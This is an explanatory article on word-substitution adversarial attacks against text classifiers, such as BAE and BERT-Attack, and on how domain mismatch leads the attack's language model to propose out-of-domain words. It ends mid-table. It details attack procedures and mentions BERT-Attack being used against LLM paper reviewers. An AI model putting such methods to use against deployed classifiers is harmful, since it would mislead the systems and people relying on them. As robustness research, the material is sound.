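# Domain mismatch between the language model behind a text attack and the classifier it targets

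## How a word-substitution attack uses a language model

In attacks on text classifiers, domain mismatch is the difference between the text the attacker's language model was trained on and the text the classifier handles. Many of these attacks replace a few words of a passage with words from a language model. If that model was trained on general text and the passage is a film review, a replacement word can be grammatical but belong to another subject.

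A text classifier is a program that assigns a passage one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or World, Sports, Business or Science for a news item. It usually also returns a score for every label, which serves as a measure of its confidence. Developers train it on passages that people have already labelled. Research in this field often uses two collections of film reviews: MR, whose entries are single sentences of about 20 words, and IMDB, whose reviews average about 215 words.

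An adversarial example is a text that someone has altered so that a classifier gets it wrong while a human reader would still give it the original label. The classifier under attack is called the victim classifier, or the victim. The condition about the human reader is hard to meet because readers can see every changed word, whereas an attacker can change the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to see. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) required an altered text not only to fool the victim but also to keep the same label from human readers, mean the same as the original, and read as natural, grammatical language.

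Most of the attacks discussed here are black-box attacks, in which the attacker cannot inspect the victim's design, parameters or training data. The attacker can only send the victim texts and look at the labels and scores it returns. Each text sent is a query. A white-box attacker, by contrast, has access to the victim's internals and can use them to calculate which words matter most. Some deployed systems return only a label, which is a serious obstacle because these attacks rely on the scores to guide their word substitutions.

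The attack also uses a masked language model, such as BERT or RoBERTa. This model is trained on a large body of unlabeled text with some of the words hidden, and it learns to give high probability to the hidden words based on the words on both sides. It can then produce a ranked list of words that would fit at any position in a sentence. An attacker can use that list as a thesaurus that takes the rest of the sentence into account. In this role, the model is called the attack model, and the words it proposes are called candidate words. The attack model is separate from the victim, even if both started as copies of BERT.

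### The attack on one short review

*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020), the paper that introduced the attack of that name, gives as one example the review "This film offers many delights and surprises", which a BERT classifier correctly labels positive.

The attack begins by finding out which words the victim depends on. It hides each word in turn and records how far the score for the correct label falls. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, write this as

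I(w) = o_y(S) − o_y(S without w)

where S is the sentence, y the correct label, and o_y the victim's output for that label. Suppose the score for "positive" is 0.96 on the whole review and 0.70 with "many" hidden. Then I(many) is 0.26. If hiding "film" brings the score down to 0.81, I(film) is 0.15, and "many" comes first in the ranking. (These scores are invented; the review and the outcome below are real.) A person might have picked "delights" as the word that matters, but the ranking depends only on the victim's scores. Attacks differ slightly in what hiding means. BERT-Attack puts a mask in the word's place, and BAE deletes the word.

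BAE next masks "many" and takes the K most probable fillers from BERT, with K set to 50. Words such as "several", "enough" and "few" would fit the gap. Filters remove some of these candidates. The attack then puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and queries the classifier. If any candidate causes a misclassification, the attack stops, and if several do, BAE keeps the one whose sentence is most similar to the original. If none does, BAE keeps the candidate that most lowers the correct label's probability and moves to the next word in the ranking, leaving the earlier change in place. The attack fails if it runs out of words.

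BAE changed two of this review's seven words, producing "This movie offers enough delights and surprises", and the victim's label changed to negative. "Enough" is a little less enthusiastic than "many", but hardly anyone would call the result a negative review.

Ranking words by importance takes queries, but it makes the attack more effective. Li and colleagues attacked a victim that decides whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy fell from 85.1% to 7.9% when the attack started with the most important words, to 20.2% when it took words in random order, and to 27.2% when it started with the least important.

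*TextAttack* (2020), which describes a widely used library for such experiments, divides any attack into four parts: a goal function that checks whether the attack has succeeded, constraints that reject bad changes, a transformation that generates possible changes, and a search method that selects which changes to try. The masked language model is part of the transformation, so researchers can replace it with another model and keep everything else the same. Otherwise, it would be hard to isolate the effect of domain mismatch.

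### Hiding the word or leaving it visible

BAE and BERT-Attack appeared within months of each other, but they differ in a way that strongly affects whether a substitution preserves meaning. BERT-Attack leaves the original word in place while BERT generates candidates, whereas BAE masks it, so BERT can use only the surrounding words. Garg and Ramakrishnan point out that in "the food was good", "bad" fits the gap as well as any other word.

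BERT-Attack masks words only to score them. To generate candidates, it passes the whole unmasked sentence through BERT and takes the K most probable words at each position. Because the input includes the original word, the predictions lean towards words like it. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with masking using the sentence "I like the cat", where "dog" is just as fluent if "cat" is masked. Their method also needs less computation than BAE, since one pass through BERT supplies candidates for every position, while BAE needs a new pass for each word it masks. Leaving the word unmasked still doesn't guarantee a similar meaning, and the paper acknowledges that the candidates are sometimes antonyms or irrelevant words.

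BERT splits rare words into several pieces, so BERT-Attack replaces them by combining candidate pieces and ranking the combinations by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Without this step, the attack left the victim classifier with 7.1% accuracy on Yelp reviews instead of 5.1%.

A third method, CLARE, comes from *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). Like BAE, it masks words and fills them in, usually with a small version of RoBERTa as the attack model. It can also insert a word or merge two neighbouring words into one. It finds the best change at every position before choosing where to make one. The paper loosely describes BERT-Attack as another mask-and-fill method, but BERT-Attack does not mask the word it replaces.

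### What came before: synonyms without context

Earlier attacks took their candidates from fixed lists. PWWS, which Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, looks up each word in WordNet, a large lexical database, and picks the synonym that most lowers the probability of the correct label. It sets the order of replacement by multiplying that drop by the word's normalised importance, so a word comes early if the classifier depends on it and it has a damaging synonym. TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, instead uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are closer together for words with similar meanings. It takes up to 50 of each word's nearest neighbours as candidates.

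Neither PWWS nor TextFooler uses the rest of the sentence when generating candidate substitutes for a word. In one PWWS example, replacing "funny" with "laughable" in an IMDB movie review changes the classifier's prediction from positive with 97% confidence to negative with 75%. WordNet may treat the two words as synonyms, but calling a film "laughable" is an insult, so the new prediction is understandable. TextFooler's version of the review about delights and surprises reads "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises".

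Li and colleagues measured this gap in fluency in their CLARE experiments. On Yelp reviews with an average perplexity of 51.5, TextFooler's outputs averaged 163.3 and BERT-Attack's averaged 90.8. TextFooler added 1.23 grammatical errors per text, while BERT-Attack added 0.27. When Li and colleagues gave TextFooler a language model to filter out candidates that did not fit the sentence, its perplexity fell to 90.0, but its success rate fell from 77.0% to 34.0%. Much of TextFooler's success therefore seems to have come from words that did not fit their context.

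### The filters and what gets past them

A masked language model has the opposite weakness. It suggests words that fit the sentence, but its training doesn't require them to keep the meaning of the word they replace, so the filters are needed to reject words that change the meaning.

A part-of-speech filter keeps a candidate only if it is the same part of speech as the original word. This helps keep the sentence grammatical but does little to preserve its meaning. For example, the filter allows "bad" to replace "good" because both are adjectives.

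BERT-Attack catches that case in sentiment tasks with an antonym list. It also discards stop words, which are very common function words such as "the". But a substitute can be wrong without being an antonym. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) shows a BAE attack on an MR review that changes "a powerful" piece of filmmaking to "a short" one. "Short" is an adjective, like "powerful", but it is not an antonym of it.

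The sentence-similarity filter is the most general. A program called the Universal Sentence Encoder turns the original and altered texts into vectors, and the attack rejects the change if the cosine of the angle between them is below a threshold, 0.8 in BAE. One wrong word in an otherwise identical text may barely change the vector, so the filter can miss it. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's own tests, the version of BAE that inserts words as well as replacing them scored higher on similarity than plain replacement, but human raters mostly judged it worse. *WADBERT* (2026), which describes a detector for malicious web requests, reports similarity scores of 0.92 and 0.97 for BERT-Attack on its two datasets, and cautions that such scores do not guarantee that a request is valid or still works as an attack.

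CLARE adds a threshold on the masked model's probability. In an experiment on news items, it succeeded on 79.1% of texts with all restrictions in place. Without the similarity filter, it succeeded on 82.4%, but average similarity fell from 0.76 to 0.70. Without the probability threshold, it succeeded on 95.7%, but perplexity nearly doubled, from 86.0 to 162.8, and similarity fell to 0.61. An attack's success rate therefore means little unless we know how strict its filters were.

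None of these filters checks whether a candidate word fits the subject matter of the victim classifier. In another MR review that Singh and colleagues reprint, emotions "cascade over the screen", and BAE changes "the screen" to "the pages". Both words are nouns and both sentences are fluent, but the altered one seems to be about a book.

### Measuring success

Attack success rate is the share of attacked texts that the victim misclassifies because of the attack. Many papers instead report the victim's accuracy after the attack. If the attack skips texts that the victim already got wrong, the success rate equals the drop in accuracy divided by the accuracy before the attack. Query count is the average number of calls to the victim per text. It indicates the attack's cost and its risk of detection, since a real service may limit or notice repeated calls. The share of words changed is a rough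 guide to how much of the original survives, though one bad substitution can alter the meaning more than five good ones.

BERT-Attack's results of 2020 made its reputation. The victims were BERT classifiers, and Li and colleagues tested 1,000 texts from each dataset.

| Dataset | Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | TextFooler | 95.6% | 6.6% | 12.8% | 743 |
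| Yelp | BERT-Attack | 95.6% | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 90.9% | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |

By the conversion above, BERT-Attack succeeded on about 95% of the Yelp reviews and 87% of the IMDB reviews that the victim classifiers had classified correctly. Based on the average review lengths, it changed about six words in a Yelp review and nine in an IMDB review. BERT-Attack and TextFooler are close in accuracy, and BERT-Attack's advantage is mainly that it changes fewer words and makes fewer queries.

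The headline figures do not hold in every setting. When Li and colleagues ran both attacks for the CLARE comparison, on Yelp reviews of at most 100 words, the order reversed, with TextFooler succeeding on 77.0% and BERT-Attack on 71.8%. Results also depend on the victim. On MR, BAE's replacement attack reduced a BERT victim's accuracy to 44.05%, while TextFooler reduced it to 30.74%, although BAE was slightly stronger against older kinds of network. Garg and Ramakrishnan attribute this to the shared origin of the attack model and the victim, since words that BERT rates as likely may do little to disturb a classifier built from BERT.

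### Where masked-model substitution stands now

These attacks now serve mainly as baselines for comparison. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark for Bangla, calls TextFooler and BAE standard baselines. Singh and colleagues (2026) still treated BAE as state of the art when they tested a genetic algorithm against it. BAE cut a BERT classifier's accuracy on MR from 84.24% to 36.49% with about 63 queries per review. The genetic algorithm cut it to 19.51%, but needed twice as many queries and changed about 50% more words. Defenders use the attacks too. In *RTD-Guard*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) call word-level attacks the most prevalent threat to language systems in production, and list BAE among the attacks their detector is meant to catch. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) used BERT-Attack against large language models that review scientific papers.

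Newer attacks also use the technique as a component. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, take candidates from RoBERTa but replace the one-word-at-a-time procedure with a search that tracks several partly altered texts at once. They report success rates above 99%, though human judges found that few of the outputs they checked kept the original meaning. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) inserts BERT's suggestions to set off an attack detector while the classifier's answer stays correct.

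Other researchers have moved away from masked models because the words these models suggest can change a sentence's meaning. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HQA-VLAttack*, attack systems that match images with text, and observe that a masked model can fill the gap in "I ... you" with "love" or "hate". They went back to word embeddings and kept BERT-Attack only for words that the embeddings do not cover. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) uses edits to single characters instead of word changes.

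Older attack recipes look weak against newer systems. *JevAdvBench* (2026) reports that synonym swaps and search-based recipes have little effect on Jev, a recent decision model. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on misinformation detectors built around large language models. Word- and character-level methods, including CLARE, succeeded at most 3.9% of the time, while a language model that rewrote whole sentences succeeded between 20% and 40% of the time. The paper acknowledges that the comparison puts the older methods at a disadvantage. The detectors returned only a verdict, so those methods had to find their substitutions on stand-in models, and the results would not necessarily carry over to the detectors.

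## Why a general language model offers words from another domain

*Towards Semantics- and Domain-Aware Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of an out-of-domain substitution, meaning a replacement that fits the grammar but belongs to another subject. The BAE attack replaced "performances" with "finances" in the film review "the performances are immaculate, with roussillon providing comic relief". The new sentence is still complimentary, but it praises finances instead of acting.

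Zhang and colleagues attribute the error to the attack model's training. They argue that a model that learned from text like Wikipedia can propose words that do not belong in film reviews. This is plausible but incomplete, because the words "comic relief" are still in the sentence, and a good language model should be able to use them to work out that the subject is not money. The rest of the explanation draws on probability theory and on how the attack chooses among candidate words. It is a theoretical argument, and the probabilities that illustrate it are invented.

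### Averaging over domains

BERT learned from Wikipedia and a large collection of books, as Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020) note in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*. Those sources cover films, companies, medicine, law and much else. When such a model fills a gap, its prediction is roughly a weighted average of the predictions that specialists in each subject would make:

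p(w | c) = Σ_d p(d | c) × p(w | c, d)

Here w is a candidate word, c is the context (the visible words around the gap) and d is a domain. The term p(w | c, d) is the probability of the word in that context within domain d. The weight p(d | c) is the probability that a text with this context comes from domain d. The sum runs over all the domains in the training text.

*Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) connects this formula, a basic identity of probability, to trained models. Training adjusts a model to make the actual words in its data as probable as possible. The best possible model therefore gives each word a probability equal to its frequency in that context in the pooled data. This frequency is a weighted average of the word's frequencies in that context in the separate domains. If domain d makes up a share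 λ_d of the data, and context c has frequency D_d(c) within it, the weight on d is proportional to λ_d × D_d(c). So a domain gets a large weight if the training data contain a lot of it or if the context is typical of it.

Belenki and colleagues prove this for models that predict the next word from the preceding ones, and for an ideal model that can represent any distribution. The algebra is the same when the context includes words on both sides of the gap. Real models only approximate the ideal, but the approximation seems useful. When they tried to predict which mixtures of training data would give the best models, adding averages of single-domain models to a simple linear predictor raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.65 to 0.95.

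Masked models' predictions can also be inconsistent with each other. In *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, Young, Chen and You (2023) compared the predictions a model makes when different words are hidden, and found that often no single probability distribution over whole sentences could produce them all. The problem appeared in models ranging from BERT to one with 20 billion parameters. The formula describes an ideal model, whose predictions would be consistent, so it can describe BERT only roughly.

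Now take the gap in "the ____ are immaculate". On its own, this phrase could come from a hotel review, a car advertisement or a report on a company's accounts. Suppose that a general model gives a weight of 0.1 to film reviews and 0.3 to business writing. Within business writing, "finances" fills the gap with probability 0.04, and within film reviews with probability 0.0001. "Performances" has a probability of 0.05 in film reviews and, for simplicity, zero everywhere else. The remaining domains contribute nothing to either word. Then:

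- finances: 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.012
- performances: 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005

"Finances" comes out more than twice as likely as "performances", although within film reviews "performances" is 500 times as likely as "finances".

### What the rest of the sentence changes

The review continues "with roussillon providing comic relief", which is a common sort of phrase in film reviews and a rare one in business writing. Suppose that these words raise the film weight to 0.9 and cut the business weight to 0.02:

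- finances: 0.02 × 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0009
- performances: 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045

"Performances" is now about fifty times as likely as "finances". The odds of film against business have risen from 1:3 to 45:1, which is a large but plausible change. By Bayes' rule, it requires the additional words to be 135 times as likely in a film review as in business writing.

BERT does pick up this kind of information. Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, used BERT to process 2,000 sentences from each of five domains: subtitles, medical documents, European Union law, translations of the Koran, and software manuals. A clustering program then sorted the resulting vectors into five groups without information about where the sentences came from. When the researchers labelled each group with its most common domain, the label was right for 87.66% of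 the sentences. The sentences in the wrong group tended to be short, averaging 11.62 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 20.5 overall. One was the subtitle "Push it up to the front of the screen", which the program grouped with the software manuals. The review about Roussillon has only nine words, so its domain may be harder than usual to identify. The experiment also shows only that BERT's vectors contain the information, and BERT's word predictions may not make full use of it.

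Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *DEMix Layers*, built language models with explicit weights for eight domains. Each model has a separate component, or expert, for each domain and combines the experts' predictions by the same formula, updating the weights by Bayes' rule as it processes the text. On kinds of text absent from training, the smallest model had an average perplexity of 27.2 when all experts counted equally and 21.9 when the weights followed the text, so context helps considerably. But even after about 100,000 tokens of Reddit comments, the largest model gave only around 80% of the weight to its Reddit expert, with 11% going to general web text and 8% to news. Some of that spread is reasonable, because people on Reddit discuss the news, but a nine-word review provides far less evidence of its domain than 100,000 tokens do.

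A small weight left on another domain can substantially raise the probability of an unlikely word. In the second calculation, business writing has a weight of only 0.02, yet it supplies about nine tenths of the probability of "finances". A model trained only on film reviews would give the word a probability of 0.0001, and the general model gives it nine times that.

The training text may also contain little or nothing from the target domain. The formula then has no proper film-review term, and the nearest substitute might be encyclopedia articles about films, which mention performances but seldom call them immaculate. In a test by Gururangan and colleagues, a model trained without any product reviews had a perplexity of 43.0 on such reviews, compared with 20.5 for a model trained with them.

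Averaging therefore makes "finances" more likely than it should be, but the word probably still ranks far below the film vocabulary in this sentence. An attack that used only the model's top suggestions would rarely make this mistake.

### The search favours damaging words

BAE goes much further down the ranking, to the fiftieth candidate. Probabilities add up to at most 1, so the fiftieth word has a probability of at most 0.02, and usually far less. Zhang and colleagues list BAE's ten most likely words for the Roussillon review, and "finances" is not among them, so the search presumably found it lower down.

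The attack then chooses among its candidates by their effect on the victim classifier, which can make out-of-domain words much more likely to be chosen. Suppose that 5 of the 50 candidates are out of domain, and that each has a 20% chance of flipping the victim's label, against 4% for each of the other 45. On average, the 5 produce one success and the 45 produce 1.8, so out-of-domain words are 10% of the candidates but about 36% of the successes.

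Only the ratio between the two rates matters for this share, so it is still 36% with rates of 5% and 1%. If out-of-domain words are twice as likely as the others to flip the label, the share falls to 18%. If they are equally likely, it is 10%, and selection does not increase it. The argument therefore depends on unfamiliar words flipping labels more often. There is some reason to expect this, since a classifier trained on film reviews has had few examples to teach it that "finances" has no bearing on whether a film is good. But this needs evidence, and the most direct evidence comes from measuring how far adversarial examples lie from the victim's training data.

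Experiments with probability thresholds suggest that improbable words help an attack. When Li and colleagues made BERT-Attack discard its least probable candidates on IMDB, the victim's accuracy after the attack rose from 11.4% to 12.4%, so the discarded words had accounted for a few of the successes. Removing CLARE's probability threshold, as described earlier, had a much larger effect. But words can be improbable for many reasons, including bad grammar, so neither result isolates the effect of domain.

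The 36% is also a share of the words that would work, and the attack still has to choose one of them. BAE prefers the most similar sentence, which may favour a word from the right domain, while BERT-Attack stops at the first candidate that fools the victim. When no candidate flips the label, both attacks choose the most damaging candidate that passed the filters, so a damaging word from another domain is most likely to be chosen in this case.

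An out-of-domain word that fails to flip the label stays in the text as the attack continues. In BAE, it can make another out-of-domain word more likely, because Garg and Ramakrishnan mask each new word in the altered text rather than the original. Suppose "finances" had replaced "performances" without flipping the label, and BAE then masked "comic". The model would be filling the gap in "the finances are immaculate, with roussillon providing ____ relief", where "tax" and "debt" are now quite good answers. BERT-Attack avoids this problem by taking all its candidates from the original text, where "performances" is still visible and should also make film-related words more likely.

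Longer texts give an attack more chances to insert an out-of-domain word. BERT-Attack changes about nine words in a typical IMDB review. If each replacement had an independent one-in-ten chance of being out of domain, 61% of the altered reviews would contain at least one such word, even without any selection effect.

### Specialised words that BERT stores in pieces

The attack model's vocabulary also limits which words it can propose. BERT has about 30,000 tokens. Some are common whole words, and others are fragments, called word pieces, that it combines to form rarer words. A masked model fills each gap with one token, so a word that BERT stores only in pieces cannot fill a single gap.

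Medical text shows the difficulty best. According to Gu and colleagues, BERT's vocabulary contains "diabetes", "leukemia" and "insulin" as whole words, but BERT splits "lymphoma" into l-ym-ph-oma, "naloxone" into na-lo-xon-e, and "acetyltransferase" into seven pieces. To measure how often this happens, El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues (2020), in *CharacterBERT*, built a second vocabulary from clinical notes and biomedical abstracts and applied both to a million tokens of medical text. About 13% of the word occurrences were whole in the medical vocabulary but split in BERT's, such as "paracetamol", which became para-ce-tam-ol.

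Suppose BAE masks the name of a drug in a medical report. BERT can suggest "insulin" or "lithium", which are single tokens, but not "naloxone", "lidocaine" or "clonidine", which it splits into several. When a specialised word cannot appear on the list of suggestions, another word takes its place, and that word may well be a general one.

Putting several gaps in a row works poorly. Kalinsky, Kushilevitz and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Effective Multi-Token Completion from Masked Language Models*, predicted how many tokens were missing and then had BERT fill the gaps in turn. The first suggestion was correct 6.6% of the time for phrases of one or two tokens, compared with 13.5% for ordinary BERT on single-token phrases. They think accuracy was probably lower because BERT predicts the first token without information about the second.

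BERT-Attack's method of combining pieces has limits too. It replaces a word of four pieces with another combination of four pieces, and with 50 candidates for each piece there are 6.25 million combinations to rank. It can only replace a single-token word with another single token, so it could never turn "insulin" into "naloxone". Further training on medical text doesn't solve the problem by itself. Gu and colleagues point out that models which continue BERT's training normally keep its original vocabulary, which they consider a major disadvantage.

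Word pieces matter much less in general text. *PMI-Masking* (2020) reports an average of only 1.08 tokens per word in BERT's training text. Kalinsky and colleagues found that only 10.2% of about 93,000 names and noun phrases frequent in Wikipedia and books were single tokens, even though more than half were single words. This is compatible with the 1.08 average because a small number of very common words make up most of any running text, while a list of distinct phrases counts each rare name as much as each common noun. Film reviews consist largely of ordinary words, and both "performances" and "finances" are single tokens, so word pieces cannot explain the Roussillon example. They may still be an important cause of bad substitutions in medical reports.

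### Why the filters miss the error

"Finances" can pass all the filters that these attacks commonly use. It is a plural noun like "performances" and is not its antonym. The sentence's similarity score can easily stay high enough because eight of the nine words are unchanged. Checking fluency with a general language model doesn't help much either, because that model averages over domains in the same way as the attack model.

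A domain check would have to measure how likely the word is in film reviews. Zhang and colleagues instead put that information into the attack model by training it on related reviews. For the Roussillon review, their attack produced "the script are immaculate". "Script" belongs in a film review, but the sentence is now ungrammatical. Their attack also has a part-of-speech filter, which evidently accepted a singular noun in place of a plural one.

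### Out-of-domain words and changed meaning

Zhang and colleagues treat a change of meaning as a separate defect from a domain error. In their example, BERT-Attack changed "top" to "bottom" in a review saying that a film "rivals the top japanese animations of recent vintage". This turned the compliment into an insult, but both words are normal in film reviews, so there is no domain error.

Whether the result counts as an adversarial example depends on the defect. A human reader would probably still label the "finances" sentence positive, so the victim's negative label is a mistake, even if the sentence looks odd. A reader might well label the "bottom" sentence negative. If so, the victim's new label is correct, and the sentence is not an adversarial example because the attack changed the review's sentiment.

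A substitute word can come from another domain, change the meaning of the sentence, or do both, as "finances" does. Replacing "comic relief" with "comic alleviation" would roughly keep the meaning but use a word from medical writing. "Script" stays within the domain, but the sentence then praises the writing instead of the acting. A rule that allows only synonyms would therefore reject "finances" and "script" but could accept "alleviation".

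Domains also lack sharp boundaries. A review of a film about a bankrupt family could naturally mention finances, and Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still disagree about what a domain is. The averaging formula suggests treating being out of domain as a matter of degree. A word is out of domain to the extent that a general model gives it a higher probability in that position than a model of the target domain would. For "finances", those probabilities are 0.0009 and 0.0001. By that measure, "bottom" may not be out of domain. Training the attack model on more film reviews should make "finances" less likely, but there is no reason to expect the same for "bottom".

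## Measuring the gap between general text and a target domain

If a general model's suggestions are an average over domains, they should be worst where the target text differs most from the model's training text. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) measured that difference for RoBERTa in two ways. They then continued RoBERTa's training on text from each target domain (biomedical papers, computer science papers, news articles and Amazon product reviews) and measured again. Their figures are for a 2019 model, and newer models were trained on far more text.

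### Counting shared words

One measure of vocabulary overlap is the percentage of frequent words that two domains share. For each domain, the researchers listed the 10,000 most frequent words in a sample of documents, excluding stop words. RoBERTa's exact training text was not public, so they approximated it with text from similar sources, including books, stories, Wikipedia and news.

News and reviews shared many words with this general sample, while both kinds of scientific paper shared far fewer. Reviews and news had 40% of their words in common with each other. Gururangan and colleagues expected further training to help most in domains that had little overlap with the general sample.

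The comparison favours news because the general sample included articles from RealNews, the same collection that supplied the news domain. A more basic limitation is that the lists record which words are common but not the contexts in which they occur. "Finances" and "performances" are both ordinary words, and the lists for general text and reviews could easily both contain them. The overlap would then not show that a general model might put one where the other belongs.

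### Predicting hidden words

The other measure is masked-word loss, which does take context into account. Researchers hide words in text they kept out of training and record the probability p that the model gives to each hidden word. The loss is the average of −ln p, so a lower loss means a better fit. In *Domain adaptation of Russian ModernBERT for long legal documents*, Litvak, Gvozdetsky and colleagues (2026) illustrate the scale with a probability of 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.693, and a probability of 0.8, which gives 0.223.

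RoBERTa's loss on the general sample was 1.19. On the four domains, before and after further training on each, it was:

| Domain | Loss before | Loss after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 1.32 | 0.99 | −0.33 |
| Computer science papers | 1.63 | 1.34 | −0.29 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.10 | 1.93 | −0.17 |
| News | 1.08 | 1.16 | +0.08 |

In biomedical papers, the typical probability of the right word (the geometric mean) rose from about 27% to 37%.

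Reviews share much of their vocabulary with general text, yet they had the highest loss of the four. Biomedical papers, with a much less familiar vocabulary, had a lower one. The two measures capture different things, and a standard identity shows why. If q(w | c) is the true frequency of word w in context c within the domain, and p(w | c) is the model's probability, the expected loss is

loss = H + D, where D = Σ_w q(w | c) × ln( q(w | c) / p(w | c) )

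with both terms averaged over contexts. H is the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect model of the domain. D is the extra loss from the model's errors, so it is the part that reflects domain mismatch.

Reviews probably have a high H. The Amazon reviews average about 85 tokens, compared with about 2,800 for the biomedical papers, so they give a model less context for guessing a missing word. Litvak and colleagues found that their general Russian model's loss on court decisions fell from 0.775 to 0.515 when the cutoff was raised from 512 tokens to 8,192, although the longer excerpts also contained different hidden words. Reviewers may also write less predictably than scientists.

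H depends only on the text, so the change in loss is a better guide to the gap than the loss itself. D cannot be negative, so the original gap was at least as large as the drop in loss. By this measure, the scientific papers were furthest from RoBERTa's training text, followed by reviews and then news, which agrees with the vocabulary comparison. The loss rose slightly for news, probably because RoBERTa's training text already contained a lot of news, which left little to learn.

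The loss depends only on the probability of the word that was actually there, so a small improvement in loss can accompany a large change in the probabilities of the unlikely words that an attack tries. In the invented figures for the Roussillon review, the general model gave "performances" a probability of 0.045 and the film-review model gave it 0.05. Switching models would reduce the loss at that position only from 3.10 to 3.00, but the probability of "finances", the word that could spoil the attack, would fall by a factor of nine.

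Most of the hidden words also matter little to an attacker. In *NB-MLM*, Arefyev, Kharchev and Shelmanov (2021) found that the tokens a model most often has to predict when it trains on IMDB are "the", the comma and the full stop. They changed the sampling to favour words whose frequency differs between positive and negative reviews, and the most common targets then included "great", "acting", "script" and "performance". With this method, a fifth of the usual training on Amazon reviews produced an IMDB classifier about as accurate as the full training did. They tested only classification, but a loss calculated on words like these would also be more informative to an attacker than the usual average.

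Further training on reviews made RoBERTa worse at predicting other text. Its loss rose from 1.19 to 2.07 on the general sample and from 1.08 to 2.27 on news. This is a drawback in a general-purpose model, but it might help someone attacking a review classifier if the model also became less likely to suggest news vocabulary inside reviews. The losses don't show whether it did, because they measure predictions inside news articles. Gururangan and colleagues caution that losses across domains can be a "noisy predictor" of similarity. The model trained on reviews did worst on every other domain, perhaps because reviews are so short.

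### How the further training works

Domain-adaptive pre-training continues a model's masked-word training on unlabelled text from the target domain, with about 15% of the tokens hidden. Gururangan and colleagues ran 12,500 steps of about 2,000 sequences each, roughly one pass through each domain's collection.

Task-adaptive pre-training uses the same method on a much smaller body of text, the classification task's training set with the labels removed. The researchers made 100 passes through it, hiding different words each time. For one medical task with 500 training examples, the text was 80 kilobytes instead of 47 gigabytes, and training was nearly 60 times faster.

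To test each model, they added a new classification layer and trained it on labelled examples. On IMDB, RoBERTa had an F1 score of 95.0 without further training, 95.4 after domain-adaptive training, 95.5 after task-adaptive training and 95.6 after both in turn. F1 combines two kinds of error on a scale up to 100. Arefyev and colleagues later obtained 95.8, 96.3 and 96.4 for the same three kinds of training, although their task-adaptive version also used the test reviews without their labels.

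An attacker would drop the classification layer and keep the part of the model that predicts words, as Zhang and colleagues did with their attack model. The classification scores are therefore only indirect evidence about attacks. They show that the model represents reviews a little more usefully, but neither they nor the loss show whether the fiftieth-ranked word it predicts for a masked position fits a film review or preserves the sentence's meaning. The domain-adaptive model was also trained on Amazon reviews of all kinds of products, including phones, so its loss does not measure how well it predicts words in film reviews specifically.

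Training a language model on one dataset can lower its performance on another from the same domain. RoBERTa scored 80.4 on ChemProt, a biomedical task, after further training on the unlabelled text of a different biomedical task. It scored 82.6 after training on ChemProt's own text and 81.9 with no further training. An attacker who trains a model on IMDB to attack a classifier of MR reviews may likewise gain less than the shared subject suggests. Training on the victim's own dataset carries a separate risk, because the attack model may learn words that the victim handles well.

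### Relevant text or just more text

To check whether any extra training would have produced the improvements, Gururangan and colleagues adapted RoBERTa to a deliberately unsuitable domain for each task. On IMDB, the model trained on biomedical papers scored 94.1, below the unadapted model's 95.0. A model trained on news, a neighbouring domain, also scored 95.0. On all eight tasks, adapting to the relevant domain beat adapting to the unsuitable one, which usually did no better than unadapted RoBERTa.

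The score on IMDB rose by only 0.4 points, probably because the classifier had already learned most of what it needed from 20,000 labelled reviews. The largest gain was on ACL-ARC, where the classifier identifies why one scientific paper cites another and has only 1,688 labelled examples to learn from. The score there rose from 63.0 to 75.4 after training on computer science papers.

Training on computer science papers probably helps on ACL-ARC, but the twelve-point gain in test score is a poor estimate of how much. The test set has 139 examples, and the unadapted model's score had a standard deviation of 5.8 points over five runs. On the development set, which has 114 examples, the same training raised the score only from 71.3 to 73.2. Adapting to news, an unsuitable domain for this task, also raised the test score, to 66.4.

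### Encoders trained on far more text

BERT was trained on 16 gigabytes of text and RoBERTa on about ten times as much. ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type, was trained on two trillion tokens, roughly 500 times BERT's training data. So general training data may now include much of the text that used to be considered specialised.

Several groups have tested whether further training still helps. In *BioClinical ModernBERT*, Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained ModernBERT on biomedical papers and clinical notes. In *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models*, Stammbach (2026) used US court opinions, and in *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, Peña and Herbold (2026) used bug reports and other writing by software developers. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) used biomedical text in English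 and French, and for French they started from a counterpart model, ModernCamemBERT. The table gives their results for the smaller, "base" size of model with ordinary masked-word training. The tasks are scored differently, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Text and task | Before | After | Source |
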